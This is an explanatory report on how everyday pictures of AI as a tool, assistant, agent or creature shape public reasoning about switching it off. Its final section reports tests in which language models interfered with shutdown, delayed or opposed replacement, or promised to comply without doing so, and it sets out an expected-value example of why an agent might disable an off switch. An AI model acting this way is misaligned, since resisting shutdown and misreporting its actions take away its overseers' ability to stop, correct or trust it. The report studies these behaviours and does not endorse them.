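# How everyday pictures of AI as a tool, assistant, agent or creature shape public reasoning about shutting it down

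## Mental models, metaphors and the question of switching AI off

Many people who do not build artificial intelligence (AI) systems form opinions about them by comparing AI with something familiar, such as a tool, a helper or a living thing. The comparison affects how they think about switching an AI system off. A story about a system that interfered with its own shutdown may seem absurd, or the result of a fault, to someone who thinks of AI as an appliance, but predictable to someone who thinks of it as pursuing goals. Anthropologists, linguists and psychologists were studying this sort of reasoning long before chatbots existed, and some of their best evidence concerns subjects such as home heating and crime.

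### A wrong model that still works

A mental model is a simplified idea of how something works that a person uses to predict what it will do. It can be useful without being correct. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) describes two models that Americans hold of the household thermostat. In the "feedback theory", the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room is warm enough. The furnace runs at a constant rate, so a higher setting does not heat the room faster. In the "valve theory", the dial works like a tap, and a higher setting makes heat flow faster. Heating engineers accept the first theory as a simplification and reject the second.

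A well-educated man in his thirties, whom Kempton calls Bill, explained the valve theory in full. He compared the dial to a car's gas pedal and said he might turn it up high for a while in a cold house, then turn it down. Of the 12 people in Kempton's detailed interviews, two held this theory completely and at least three held part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 new houses, 62% of the residents said a cold house would warm up more quickly with the thermostat at full. Kempton estimated from such small studies that between a quarter and a half of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, and suspected that most people mixed the two theories.

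Bill's model leads to good decisions much of the time. It correctly predicts that higher settings burn more fuel, and so that turning the heat down at night saves money. One woman told Kempton that her husband, who reasoned from the engineers' theory but didn't understand how a house loses heat, had concluded that turning it down saved nothing. A model can therefore work well for everyday purposes and fail on a question that seldom comes up, and for most users of AI, shutdown is such a question.

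Models like Bill's are also hard to change. Under questioning, he worked out a partial feedback theory because he remembered his parents' furnace switching on and off at night, but he treated that furnace as a special, more sophisticated case. Seven months later, he told Kempton that he had forgotten the idea and had probably gone back to his old habits. Three other people complained that they had repeatedly failed to talk a spouse out of turning the dial up. Kempton argued that they failed because they had offered a single belief when they needed to convey an entire theory, and because the old theory already worked well enough.

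A Michigan farmer who held the feedback theory called the heating "she" and explained that it would "kick off automatically" at the right temperature. From remarks like this, Kempton inferred that the theory was based on picturing the thermostat as a little person who senses the cold and works a switch. Here, the more accurate model went with anthropomorphic language, which gives a machine human traits, as in "it thinks" or "it wants". People can use such language to predict a machine's behaviour without believing that the machine feels anything.

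### How a metaphor carries conclusions across

Bill's comparison of a thermostat to a gas pedal rests on a shared relation, not on appearance: the further you push, the more you get. Accepting that relation let him apply what he knew about driving and conclude that a higher setting would heat the house sooner. Metaphors work in the same way when the unfamiliar thing is a social problem or a new technology. They also frame a subject, which means presenting it so that some features stand out and others recede. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) points out that framing cannot be avoided altogether, since every message has to take some form.

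*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) tested whether people carry such conclusions over from a metaphor to the problem it describes. First, 28 people imagined either a real beast preying on a city or a real virus infecting one. For the beast, they proposed hunting it down and caging or killing it. For the virus, they proposed finding the source and slowing the spread through prevention and public education. Then 485 students read a short report about rising crime in an invented city, Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and half that it was "a virus infecting" it, with the same crime statistics in both versions. Asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% of the virus group. The others favoured reforms such as better schools or work against poverty.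 Asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3% of the students pointed to the metaphor.

In a further experiment, the reports differed by only one word ("Crime is a beast" or "Crime is a virus") and still produced a gap, 71% against 54%. The gap vanished when people supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without either word, which suggests that the word had to describe crime to have an effect. The metaphor affected which aspect of the problem readers chose to investigate when it appeared in the report's opening sentence, but not when the same sentence came at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky took this to mean that readers use an early metaphor to organise what they read next. Their 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, extended the result to people who chose a policy from a list, and even to people who could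 not remember the metaphor.

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) disputed the finding. The earlier experiments had no version without a metaphor and no record of participants' opinions beforehand. Other phrases in the text, such as "defense systems have weakened", might also have reinforced either metaphor. Steen and colleagues ran one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States, the largest with 1,026 people, and added a version that called crime simply "a problem". The metaphor made no difference in any of them. In the two experiments that measured opinion before and after, readers moved towards enforcement whichever version they read, apparently because every version reported rising crime.

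In reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, argued that one answer option had changed its meaning. In 2011 people had rated "neighborhood watch" programmes at about 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but by 2014 the rating had fallen to about 37. When they reclassified that option, the large experiment by Steen and colleagues showed a metaphor effect of about five percentage points. Reclassifying an option after seeing the results provides weak evidence, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a new experiment without the disputed option. In the new experiment, 61.0% of the beast group and 53.4% of the virus group chose enforcement, a difference that was barely statistically significant. In 2011 the two researchers had described the metaphor's effect as larger than the gap between Republicans and Democrats, but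 in the new experiment it was about a third of that gap, which was 22 points.

Other research also points to a modest effect. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) tested 115 people. It found the expected pattern after excluding the many mixed answers, but no significant difference when it followed the original analysis exactly. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) pooled 91 studies with 34,783 participants. Metaphorical messages shifted beliefs and attitudes more than literal ones. The shift was larger when a metaphorical idea shaped the whole message (an election as a contest with leaders and stragglers, say) than when the metaphor lay only in the choice of words. Average effects in this field are small and vary a good deal between topics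 and audiences. Changing one word in a sentence about AI will therefore probably have little effect. A comparison that runs through everything a person hears and thinks about AI is more likely to have a real influence, though the crime experiments did not test anything that lasting.

### Four pictures of AI

A picture of AI is a mental model that rests on a comparison. Four of them matter most for shutdown.

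| Picture | What AI is, on this picture | What a speaker might say |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | An instrument that does nothing until a person uses it and has no aims of its own | "It's just software. It sits there until somebody types something." |
| Assistant | A helper that takes instructions and may misunderstand or fail, but works for its user | "It does what I ask, even if it sometimes gets the wrong end of the stick." |
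| Agent | A system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own means, whether or not it feels anything | "Give it a job and it will find its own way of getting there." |
| Creature | Something like a living or feeling being, with needs, fears or a wish to go on existing | "I think it would be frightened if you turned it off." |

People use many more comparisons than these. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (Mishra and Henriksen, 2026) collects examples from scholarship, journalism and everyday talk and arranges them on a scale from "calculator for words" to oracle and golem, noting what each group emphasizes and hides. In its account, tool comparisons emphasize usefulness and mechanism but hide the capacity for surprising outputs, while human-like comparisons emphasize social roles but hide AI's lack of real intention and accountability. The paper puts "assistant" and "agent" on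 the same level of the scale because both words liken AI to a person, but they create different expectations about shutdown. People ordinarily imagine that an assistant stops when told to, whereas the agent picture leaves open what a system will do when an order to stop conflicts with its task.

The agent and creature pictures are also easy to confuse, because people using either one say that the system "wants" something. Mishra and Henriksen draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of predicting what a thing will do. A person taking the design stance asks what it was built to do, while a person taking the intentional stance treats it as having beliefs and goals. They argue that chatbots push users towards the intentional stance, although the design stance describes the systems better. Kempton's farmer illustrates how talking about what a machine senses and does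 can help people predict its behavior. Such predictions do not require the creature picture's additional claim that the system has an inner life.

One person can hold several of these pictures. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) note in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* that many mental models may operate at once, some about "AI" in general and others about a particular product such as ChatGPT. Someone might call a chatbot a tool at work, thank it like an assistant in the evening and feel sorry for it when the company retires it. Bill did something similar with furnaces when he applied the valve theory to his own house but made an exception for his parents'. Flusberg and colleagues add that framing effects are not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves.

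### Three questions about shutdown

Shutdown resistance is behaviour by an AI system that prevents, delays or undermines an attempt to switch it off, whatever the cause. A laptop that installs an update before shutting down also delays its own switching off, but nobody thinks it wants to survive. In an AI system, the cause might be a programming error, a badly worded instruction or a goal that the system cannot reach once it has stopped.

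People who argue about shutdown often treat three questions as one: whether a system would act against a shutdown, whether it could succeed, and whether it would feel anything. The first concerns behaviour. The second depends on the system's abilities and on the off switch, meaning any dependable way for people to stop a running AI system, from a software command to cutting the power. If people can no longer stop or correct a system, the result is called loss of control. The third question concerns sentience, the capacity to feel, for example, pleasure or pain.

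Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. "It isn't alive, so it can't resist" infers behaviour from feeling, and the laptop refutes it. Someone who says "you can always pull the plug" has answered whether resistance would succeed, but not whether the system would try. "It tried to stop them, so it must have been afraid" infers feeling from behaviour, and the laptop refutes that too. A being might also feel a great deal and do nothing to save itself.

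Pauketat and colleagues observe that popular stories about AI, and some research, mix sentience with autonomy, the capacity to act and choose without step-by-step direction. Picturing AI as an agent requires assuming that it has some autonomy, but not that it is sentient. People who picture AI only as a tool or a creature may hear any warning that it could resist being shut down as a claim that the machine has come alive, and dismiss the warning for that reason.

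### How researchers find out which model a person holds

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, and people are bad at describing their own, as shown by the students who overlooked the beast and virus metaphors. Researchers therefore infer models from what people say and do, and each method misses different things.

Open questions let people supply their own comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, gathered about 12,000 answers to the prompt "AI is like ... because ...". The reason matters as much as the comparison, since one person may liken AI to a child because it learns fast and another because it needs watching. Researchers then have to sort the answers, which is difficult when they are vague. In the one-word crime experiment, many people wrote only that Addison needed more police. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had also asked what police officers were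 for, and when they used those replies to interpret the vague answers, the share of the virus group that favoured enforcement fell from 54% to 37%.

Closed questions, with a fixed list of answers, let researchers count opinions across a population and compare them over time. They cannot show what a respondent took the words to mean. A person who agrees that "humans will always be able to switch AI off" may believe that the system would comply, or only that any resistance would fail. Meanings also change, as that of "neighborhood watch" did within a few years. Earlier questions can also affect later answers. Of 43 students asked how they would heat a cold house quickly, between 24% and 46% said they would turn the thermostat past the temperature they wanted, depending on which similar situations the researchers had asked about first.

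An interviewer can follow a person's reasoning step by step and notice contradictions. Kempton could connect Bill's gas pedal comparison to his habits with the dial, which a tick-box survey would not have revealed. But a dozen interviews are weak evidence of how common a model is, and the conversation may create what the interviewer hopes to find. Bill later said that he had no feedback theory until the questions forced him to come up with one.

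Randomised experiments are the best way to test cause and effect. Researchers assign people at random to read different descriptions, so the groups differ on average only in what they have read. Across four experiments, Pauketat and colleagues told 2,702 people about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither, so they could separate the effect of each trait. This design shows how a description changes answers given soon afterwards, but not which picture of AI people have in everyday life or whether the change lasts until they next read about AI in the news.

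Researchers have mostly used these methods to measure trust, fear and views on regulation, and have seldom asked about shutdown itself. Inferring people's views on shutdown from their fear of AI can be misleading, because a person may fear what AI could do to their job without doubting that it can be switched off.

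## What 12,000 Americans said AI is like

Cheng and colleagues collected "AI is like ... because ..." answers from 12 monthly samples of about 1,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" The researchers told participants that accuracy mattered less than how they were thinking.

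The researchers blocked pasting to stop people from copying in a chatbot's answer. They also had ChatGPT answer the question 100 times and threw out 276 human answers that were too similar to one of its replies. That left 11,790 usable answers.

Two features of the study limit how widely its results apply. Participants were asked how AI *works*, which encourages them to describe a mechanism and gives them little reason to mention what AI might do if someone tried to stop it. They were also younger and better educated than the country as a whole, although Cheng and colleagues describe the samples as nationally representative. Their average age was under 38, about two thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, and people aged 65 or over made up at most 3% of any monthly sample.

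### From answers to 20 metaphors

Cheng and colleagues first sorted the answers with software. They removed the words "AI" and "artificial intelligence", which appeared in so many answers that they would have made unrelated ones look alike. A language model then turned each answer into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for answers with similar meanings. After shortening the lists to 20 numbers, the researchers ran a program that groups answers where many have similar lists. The program needs no preset number of groups and can leave out answers that don't fit. It placed about 80% of the answers in 50 groups.

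The researchers then read the groups and merged those with a common idea until they agreed on 20, which they called dominant metaphors. For example, they merged a group about stringing ideas together and another about a chef combining ingredients into "synthesizer". Finally, they added each leftover answer to the nearest metaphor if it was similar enough. About one answer in ten still did not fit any metaphor.

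The most common metaphor was "tool", with 10% of the answers, which included calculators, engines, hammers and Swiss Army knives. "Brain" also had 10%, followed by "search engine" (9%), "assistant" (8%), "robot" (8%) and "computer" (7%). Living things were less common. "Child" had 4%, "animal" 2% and "lifeform", which included plants and ecosystems, another 2%. The smallest group, "thief", had 57 answers, many of them complaints that AI copies artists' work or takes people's jobs.

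Similar answers do not always lead to the same conclusion. The "robot" group included one person who thought of the machines that fill orders at Amazon and another who thought of the Terminator, the killer robot from the films. The two would probably have very different expectations of a robot that somebody was trying to switch off. Some answers also fit their groups only loosely, such as an apple under "lifeform" and a tsunami under "unexplored realm".

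### Sorting the metaphors into the four pictures

The table below groups Cheng and colleagues' metaphors into tool, assistant, agent and creature pictures, using their published counts. The grouping is this report's, not theirs, and other readers might well place some of the metaphors differently.

| Picture | Metaphors | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Tool, search engine, computer, library, mirror, synthesizer | 39% |
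| Assistant | Assistant, teacher, friend | 13% |
| Agent | None | – |
| Creature | Child, animal, lifeform | 7% |
| Unclear | Brain, robot, future shaper, genie, unexplored realm, god, folklore, thief | 31% |
| No dominant metaphor | – | 10% |

The tool picture is much more common than the others, and many answers closely match its definition. One person compared AI to a smart calculator and added that "it still needs input to have an accurate output".

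"Brain" is the hardest metaphor to classify, and it is common enough that the choice affects the totals. One participant described "an external brain you can access to help you solve problems", which sounds like a tool. Others meant something that thinks and reasons as a person does, and in everyday experience a brain belongs to somebody with aims. Counting all the "brain" answers as tools raises the tool share from 39% to 49%. The reasons people gave support both readings, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between.

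The assistant picture most clearly fits the 8% who named an assistant or employee. One of them described "something that you can delegate certain tasks" to, and warned that it made mistakes, but did not expect it to disobey. Counting teachers and friends would raise the share, but they fit less well, because a teacher does not take orders from a pupil and a friend may refuse a request.

Even 7% is probably too high for the creature picture, because people who compared AI to something alive were mostly explaining how it improves. Most of the published answers about children concern learning (a child "absorbs and learns from those around it"), and the answers about dogs are mainly about training with rewards. A few answers do mention feelings, such as the child who is "happy to provide output and is proud of it", but none of the published examples mentions a fear of being switched off or shows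 that the person thought AI could suffer.

None of the 20 metaphors is plainly an agent, but the idea turns up in scattered answers. One person wrote that a genie "does what it is told no matter the consequences". This is close to the agent picture, because the genie can do harm without malice, by carrying out a wish too literally. Another person chose the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, and said that it has no intelligence or will of its own but "will inevitably turn on its creator".

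A third participant described a runaway train and wrote that "we can't stop it at this point". A train has no goal, so this image involves a loss of control but no agent. The participant also seems to mean the spread of AI through the world, which switching off a single system would not halt. Another participant compared AI to a bonsai tree, stressing that it stays in its pot and depends on a person to prune it. Both were thinking about control, but the software put the train under "future shaper" and the bonsai under "lifeform".

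There are several possible reasons why no agent group emerged. The question was about how AI works, and most of the products Cheng and colleagues listed when they asked about AI use were chatbots and image generators, which produce something in reply to a request. People may also understand the idea of an agent but have no everyday word for it. The familiar things that pursue aims are mostly people and animals, so someone comparing a goal-directed system to something familiar is likely to choose an employee, a dog or a child.

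### Measuring how human a comparison sounds

Cheng and colleagues also measured how far each answer treated AI as human. They adapted a score that Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, had developed and found to agree with people's own judgements. The score relies on a language model trained to fill in missing words. The researchers hide the word "AI" in a sentence and compare how likely the model is to fill the gap with "he" or "she" and how likely it is to choose "it":

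score = log [ (probability of "he" + probability of "she") ÷ probability of "it" ]

For the answer "AI is a teacher", the model fills in the blank in "___ is a teacher". Suppose, with invented figures, that it gives "he" a probability of 0.30, "she" 0.20 and "it" 0.05. Together, the human pronouns are ten times as likely as "it", and the score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 2.3. A score above zero means the sentence treats AI more like a person than a thing. For "AI is a calculator", the probabilities might be 0.01, 0.01 and 0.40, which gives a ratio of 0.05 and a score of about −3. To make the results easier to read, Cheng and colleagues mostly reported the percentage of answers that scored above zero.

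The score measures only a speaker's wording, which may differ from their beliefs. Comparisons with animals tended to score high, presumably because people often call a dog "he" or "she", so a high score does not always indicate a comparison with a human. "Lifeform" scored near the bottom, below "library", even though it included things that might grow beyond human control. The score therefore cannot distinguish the agent picture from the creature picture, and it can miss worries about control.

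The share of answers scoring above zero rose 34% in relative terms during the study. Monthly shares were roughly 20% to 30%, so this was an increase of fewer than ten answers in every hundred. The rise was fairly steady, with a correlation of 0.80 between the month and the share, where 1 would mean a perfectly straight rise. People became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, a friend, an assistant, a child, a robot or a god, and less likely to compare it to a computer or a search engine.

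Part of the increase may come from changes in who answered. White participants made up 74% of the sample in May 2023 and 63% in August 2024, and participants of colour gave more human-like comparisons on average. Each month's participants were new, so the study cannot show that any individual changed their mind.

Cheng and colleagues point to the spread of AI assistants and the release of new models during those months, but their data cannot establish a cause. The experiment *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) provides some evidence that a chatbot's design can change how people see it. Participants rated their AI on a scale from tool to friend over four weeks. On average they placed it nearer to "tool", but those whose AI behaved as if it were seeking a relationship placed it about 14 percentage points closer to "friend". Emotional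 conversations moved the rating by a further 6 points or so. If companies make their products friendlier, the public's comparisons may change even though nobody has tried to persuade them.

### Which comparisons go with trust

After giving their metaphor, participants rated on a five-point scale whether AI produces accurate output, will have a positive effect on most people, and will be safe and secure to use. Cheng and colleagues combined the ratings into a measure of trust and tested how well they could predict it. Age, gender, race, use of AI tools and the date of the survey accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the dominant metaphors raised this to 15%. Adding the anthropomorphism score and scores for how warm and competent the metaphor made AI sound raised it to 21%, which left most of the variation unexplained.

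People who used more AI tools trusted AI more, and so did people whose comparisons made it sound warm or competent. Human-like wording had a smaller effect in the same direction. All else equal, people who called AI a thief scored about 0.6 points lower on the trust scale, while those who called it a brain or a god scored slightly higher. Calling AI a tool or an assistant made no difference once the researchers accounted for warmth and competence.

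People who compared AI to a god trusted it more, even though no one can switch off a god. Participants mostly used the word for something that knows everything, just as they used "genie" for something that grants wishes. Of the 20 metaphors, all but "thief" came out as warm on average. Comparing AI to something powerful is therefore a poor sign of whether a person worries about controlling it.

Human-like comparisons do not reliably indicate trust. Women used them more than men but trusted AI less, while participants of colour used them more than white participants and trusted AI more. It is also unclear whether friendly comparisons make people trust AI more or people who already trust AI choose friendlier comparisons. Writing down a metaphor just before giving their ratings may also have affected how participants answered.

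Cheng and colleagues worry about misplaced trust, and suggest that thinking of AI as a tool may be more accurate than thinking of it as a genie or a god. That is reasonable advice for someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot's answer. But people who have learned to say "it's only a tool" may also be quicker to dismiss a report that a system interfered with an attempt to shut it down. This is an inference, since nobody in the study received such a report.

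### From robots to chatbots

Before chatbots became popular, many people thought of AI as a robot. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% gave a plausible definition, such as computers that learn or make decisions, and 25% mentioned robots, including one person whose complete answer became the paper's title.

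Cave and colleagues feared that imagining AI with a body would lead people to worry about armed robots and overlook problems such as biased algorithms. This image could also mislead people about shutdown. They can easily picture a robot in one place with a switch on its back, but software may run on many computers at once, in buildings its users never see.

People could define AI plausibly and still have dramatic expectations of it. When the survey asked respondents to rate out of ten how likely it was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", 30% gave one of the top three scores and 16% gave one of the bottom three. The statement is close to the subject of control, but a person could agree with it and still assume that the more powerful computers would stop when told to.

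Robots have since become less prominent in British answers. In the UK government's tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, people give one word for how they feel about AI. "Robot" appeared 228 times in 2022 and 103 times in 2024. The survey report suggests that people had acquired a more realistic idea of AI as they began to use chatbots. But over the same period, "scary" rose from 292 mentions to 444 and became the most common answer.

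The American comparisons end in August 2024. More recently, in February 2026, the polling organisation Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults to name, in a few words, the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%, images and videos at 7%, and generative AI and language models at 6%. Another 3% named search engines and 2% virtual assistants. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned AI agents.

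This does not show that the tool picture has declined since 2024, because Pew asked for a type of AI, while Cheng and colleagues asked for a comparison. Someone who answers "chatbot" could hold any of the four pictures. In a June 2026 YouGov poll, 10% of Americans said they had an ongoing personal friendship with a chatbot, while only 2% of the earlier answers compared AI to a friend. These figures also come from different questions, so the gap between them does not show growth.

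Only 8% thought of robots and science fiction, but the films they named are relevant to shutdown. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* as examples. In *2001*, a spaceship's computer turns on the crew after learning that they may disconnect it. In the *Terminator* series, a military system launches a nuclear war when its operators try to shut it down. People who know these stories are familiar with the idea of an AI resisting shutdown, but they know it from stories about killer machines and may easily dismiss it as fiction. The survey did not record whether anyone had those scenes in mind.

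*Welcome to the Brave New World* (2025) reports two national surveys of how Americans define AI, one about the workplace and one about everyday life. Workers emphasised efficiency and automation, while the general public linked AI to a variety of everyday technologies. People who trusted AI more also defined it more positively, much as more trusting participants chose warmer metaphors in the study by Cheng and colleagues. Because the two surveys questioned different groups, they cannot show that one person's picture of AI changes between the office and home, but they do suggest that a question about "AI" will bring different things to mind depending on whether it concerns work or everyday life.

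None of these studies included questions about whether people could switch off an AI system, or whether the system might interfere if they tried. Pollsters have asked those questions separately. Someone who thinks first of ChatGPT has probably closed its window hundreds of times without resistance. That experience may well make shutdown seem simple, but closing a chat ends only one person's conversation while the system keeps running for everyone else.

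## One report of shutdown resistance, read in four ways

In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research reported that some language models acted to prevent a shutdown after being warned during a test that it was coming. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* (2025) reported that these included models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. People who accept this report can still disagree about what happened, because each of the four pictures of AI suggests a different explanation. Later experiments have tested some of these explanations.

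### Unclear orders or an unfinished task

Palisade gave the models a task and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Of the 13 models tested, the three most capable resisted in 88% to 95% of trials, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026). Critics objected that the models had received conflicting orders, to finish and to stop, with no guidance on which mattered more.

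Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025) tested this objection in a similar setting. Without guidance, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in only 7% of 1,000 trials. The researchers counted any other response as a failure, even a brief look around before stopping, so their measure was stricter than Palisade's. When they warned the model in advance that it must allow a shutdown, it complied in 84% of trials. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else and spelled out how to comply, it complied in 100%, even when they added that a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clearest instructions, and all three models complied when the shutdown order came after they had finished the task.

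Palisade also tried clearer instructions, with less success. The instructions nearly ended the resistance in some models, but accounts differ on xAI's Grok 4, the model that resisted most. Live Science reported that stricter wording raised its rate of resistance from 93% to 97%. Thorstad gives 72% after a plain instruction to comply, and 2% after an instruction that put shutdown above everything else. Palisade had placed its instructions in different parts of the prompt, which may explain the difference between these reports. Palisade's preferred explanation for the resistance was that training had led some models to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions.

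These explanations overlap, since an unclear order to stop causes trouble only if the model is already trying to finish something. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader argued that the models had worked out that a shutdown would interfere with their task, and had simply given more weight to a clear order when they got one. Another replied that protecting one task is much weaker evidence than a general tendency towards self-preservation would be. The Google DeepMind researchers did not rule out a mild tendency towards self-preservation, but thought the test was too sensitive to wording to detect it.

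*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models for the tendency in 142 invented situations. In each one, a simulated person left an AI agent to decide something that affected the agent itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown, a replacement or tighter limits. Agents hesitated over, delayed or opposed the outcome the person needed in 26.4% of 6,944 trials, and in 70% of those cases the outcome never happened. The rates ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its Gemini 3.1 Pro.

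When agents did this, they most often cited what would happen to them (37% of cases), followed by the task (30%) and the effect on other people (19%). A stated reason may not be the real one, so Zhang and colleagues changed the situations to see whether the reasons changed too. When the agent faced restrictions instead of permanent deletion, cases citing its own fate fell from 10% of trials to 3%, while cases citing the task stayed at 12%. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, cases citing the task roughly halved and the others did not change. Both sides of the 2025 dispute therefore seem to have described something real, though how often each reason appears depends on the model and the situation.

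### Four explanations

The table sets out how a person holding each picture might reason about Palisade's report.

| Picture | Premise | Inference | Hidden assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | AI has no aims of its own | It malfunctioned or somebody misused it, so unplug it | People will notice in time, can cut the power and will want to |
| Assistant | AI works for its user | It misunderstood an order, so give clearer ones | A system that understands an order will follow it |
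| Agent | AI pursues a goal and chooses its own means | Stopping would have kept it from its goal, so it removed the obstacle | The goal outweighs anything else it has learned, including obedience |
| Creature | AI is something like a living being | It wanted to live | Only something that cares about existing would act to go on existing |

All four pictures appear in ordinary talk. In October 2025, readers of the technology site Slashdot left more than a hundred comments under the story *AI Models May Be Developing Their Own 'Survival Drive', Researchers Say*. One asked whether a calculator has a "goal" to add two numbers. Another thought the models had merely failed to do what they were asked, as usual. A third wrote that AI systems "can not complete their goals if they are terminated", and a fourth compared the behaviour to evolution, in which whatever fails to adapt dies. The commenters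 had all read the same short news item, though they are not a representative sample of the public.

### "We can always unplug it"

Cutting the power is a very old answer to worries about thinking machines. In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping such machines subordinate by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he expected humanity to feel humbled anyway. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) described "We can always unplug it!" as a common reply from roboticists to nervous onlookers. In the Slashdot discussion, one of the first suggestions was to stop instructing AI to shut down and "just create a physical switch".

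This is sound engineering advice. A switch that the system cannot reach works regardless of the system's goals, whereas an instruction to shut down works only if the system follows it. Seeing AI as a tool also guards against reading feelings into a machine. Someone who sees it this way will look first for a bug or a badly designed test, and in 2025 the test's design did turn out to matter a great deal.

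However, "fault" describes the behaviour poorly, because a random malfunction would not occur in nine trials out of ten and then vanish once the task was finished. Unplugging a system also works only if people notice that something is wrong, and what an agent tells them may not help. In the trials where Zhang and colleagues found self-preservation, the agents' words matched their actions only 43% of the time, and in another 35% the agent promised to take the necessary step but never did.

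People also have to be willing to shut the system down. One Slashdot reader doubted that anyone would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a model and then turn it off for good, and another commenter wished people luck "flipping the switch on that data center". Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) also raises the problem of willingness. To shut down a dangerous system, people must judge the danger correctly and then act on that judgement, and they may be tempted to keep the benefits instead.

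### Clearer instructions

The evidence fits the assistant picture fairly well. Someone who thought the models had misunderstood would have advised better instructions, and better instructions removed most of the resistance in Palisade's tests and all of it in Google DeepMind's. The models' written reasoning also contained signs of confusion. In a third of the cases where Gemini did not comply at once, its reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle it had been set. Google DeepMind concluded that the tests pointed to a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends any harm.

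This explanation is only partly reassuring. Someone has to foresee each conflict between orders and settle it in advance, and Google DeepMind itself warned that no user can be sure of having covered every situation. The reader who defended the goal-based account argued that an instruction to allow shutdown may prevent resistance to shutdown but still leaves the system free to protect its task in some other unwelcome way. The remaining cases in Palisade's tests also suggest that a system can understand an order and still disobey it.

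It can even be hard to say what a good assistant would do. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest resistance rates, at 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the person. The researchers counted this as delay because the person had asked the agent to decide. They acknowledged that deferring can be reasonable, and many people would expect a careful assistant to check before deleting itself.

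### The arithmetic of finishing a task

In the agent picture, a system resists shutdown because resisting gives it a better expected result, even if it has misunderstood nothing and has no wish to live. Suppose a system gets 10 points for finishing a task and 0 if it is stopped, and there is a 30% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it gets 7 points on average. If it can remove the risk by giving up 1 point, it gets 9. A system that chooses the higher number will interfere. With an added penalty of 3 points for interfering, it would get only 6 that way, so it would leave the switch alone.

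Nothing in this sum stands for fear of death. In general, interfering pays when

chance of shutdown × value of the task > cost of interfering + penalty

In the example, the left side is 3. The right side is 1 without the penalty and 4 with it. Changing the numbers gives a rough version of the 2025 experiments:

| Situation | Leave the switch alone | Interfere |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of shutdown | 7 | 9 |
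| 30% chance, penalty of 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Certain shutdown before the task is finished | 0 | 9 |
| Certain shutdown, penalty of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Certain shutdown, penalty of 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Task already finished | 10 | 9 |

Palisade told its models that shutdown was coming, so the third row is closest to its original test. An instruction that puts shutdown above everything else works like the penalty of 10. In the last row, the system already has its 10 and would only waste effort by interfering. This fits the perfect compliance that Google DeepMind found when the shutdown order came after the task, whereas a creature that wanted to live would have had as much reason to resist after the task as before it.

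The same calculation also shows why a penalty may fail. If the task were worth 100, a 30% chance of shutdown would mean an average loss of 30, and a penalty of 3 would make little difference. With the task at its original value, if the system expected people to notice interference only half the time, the penalty would average 1.5, and interfering would again score higher, by 7.5 to 7. The argument can apply even to a language model that calculates nothing like this, since training that rewards finished tasks could produce the same choices.

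The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in a 2008 conference talk, published as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009). He used the example of a chess-playing robot because it sounded harmless, and claimed that it would resist being turned off unless people designed it very carefully. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to the observation that a machine that has been turned off plays no chess. He recalled red-faced audience members shouting objections, and said that some critics accused him of "anthropomorphizing". But he had applied the same reasoning to companies and bacteria.

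The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the claim in 2012, in a thesis now known as instrumental convergence. As Thorstad describes it, the thesis holds that certain means, such as staying in operation, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, coined its best-known slogan, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Russell extends the point to "more or less any definite objective" in a passage from his book *Human Compatible* that Conitzer quotes.

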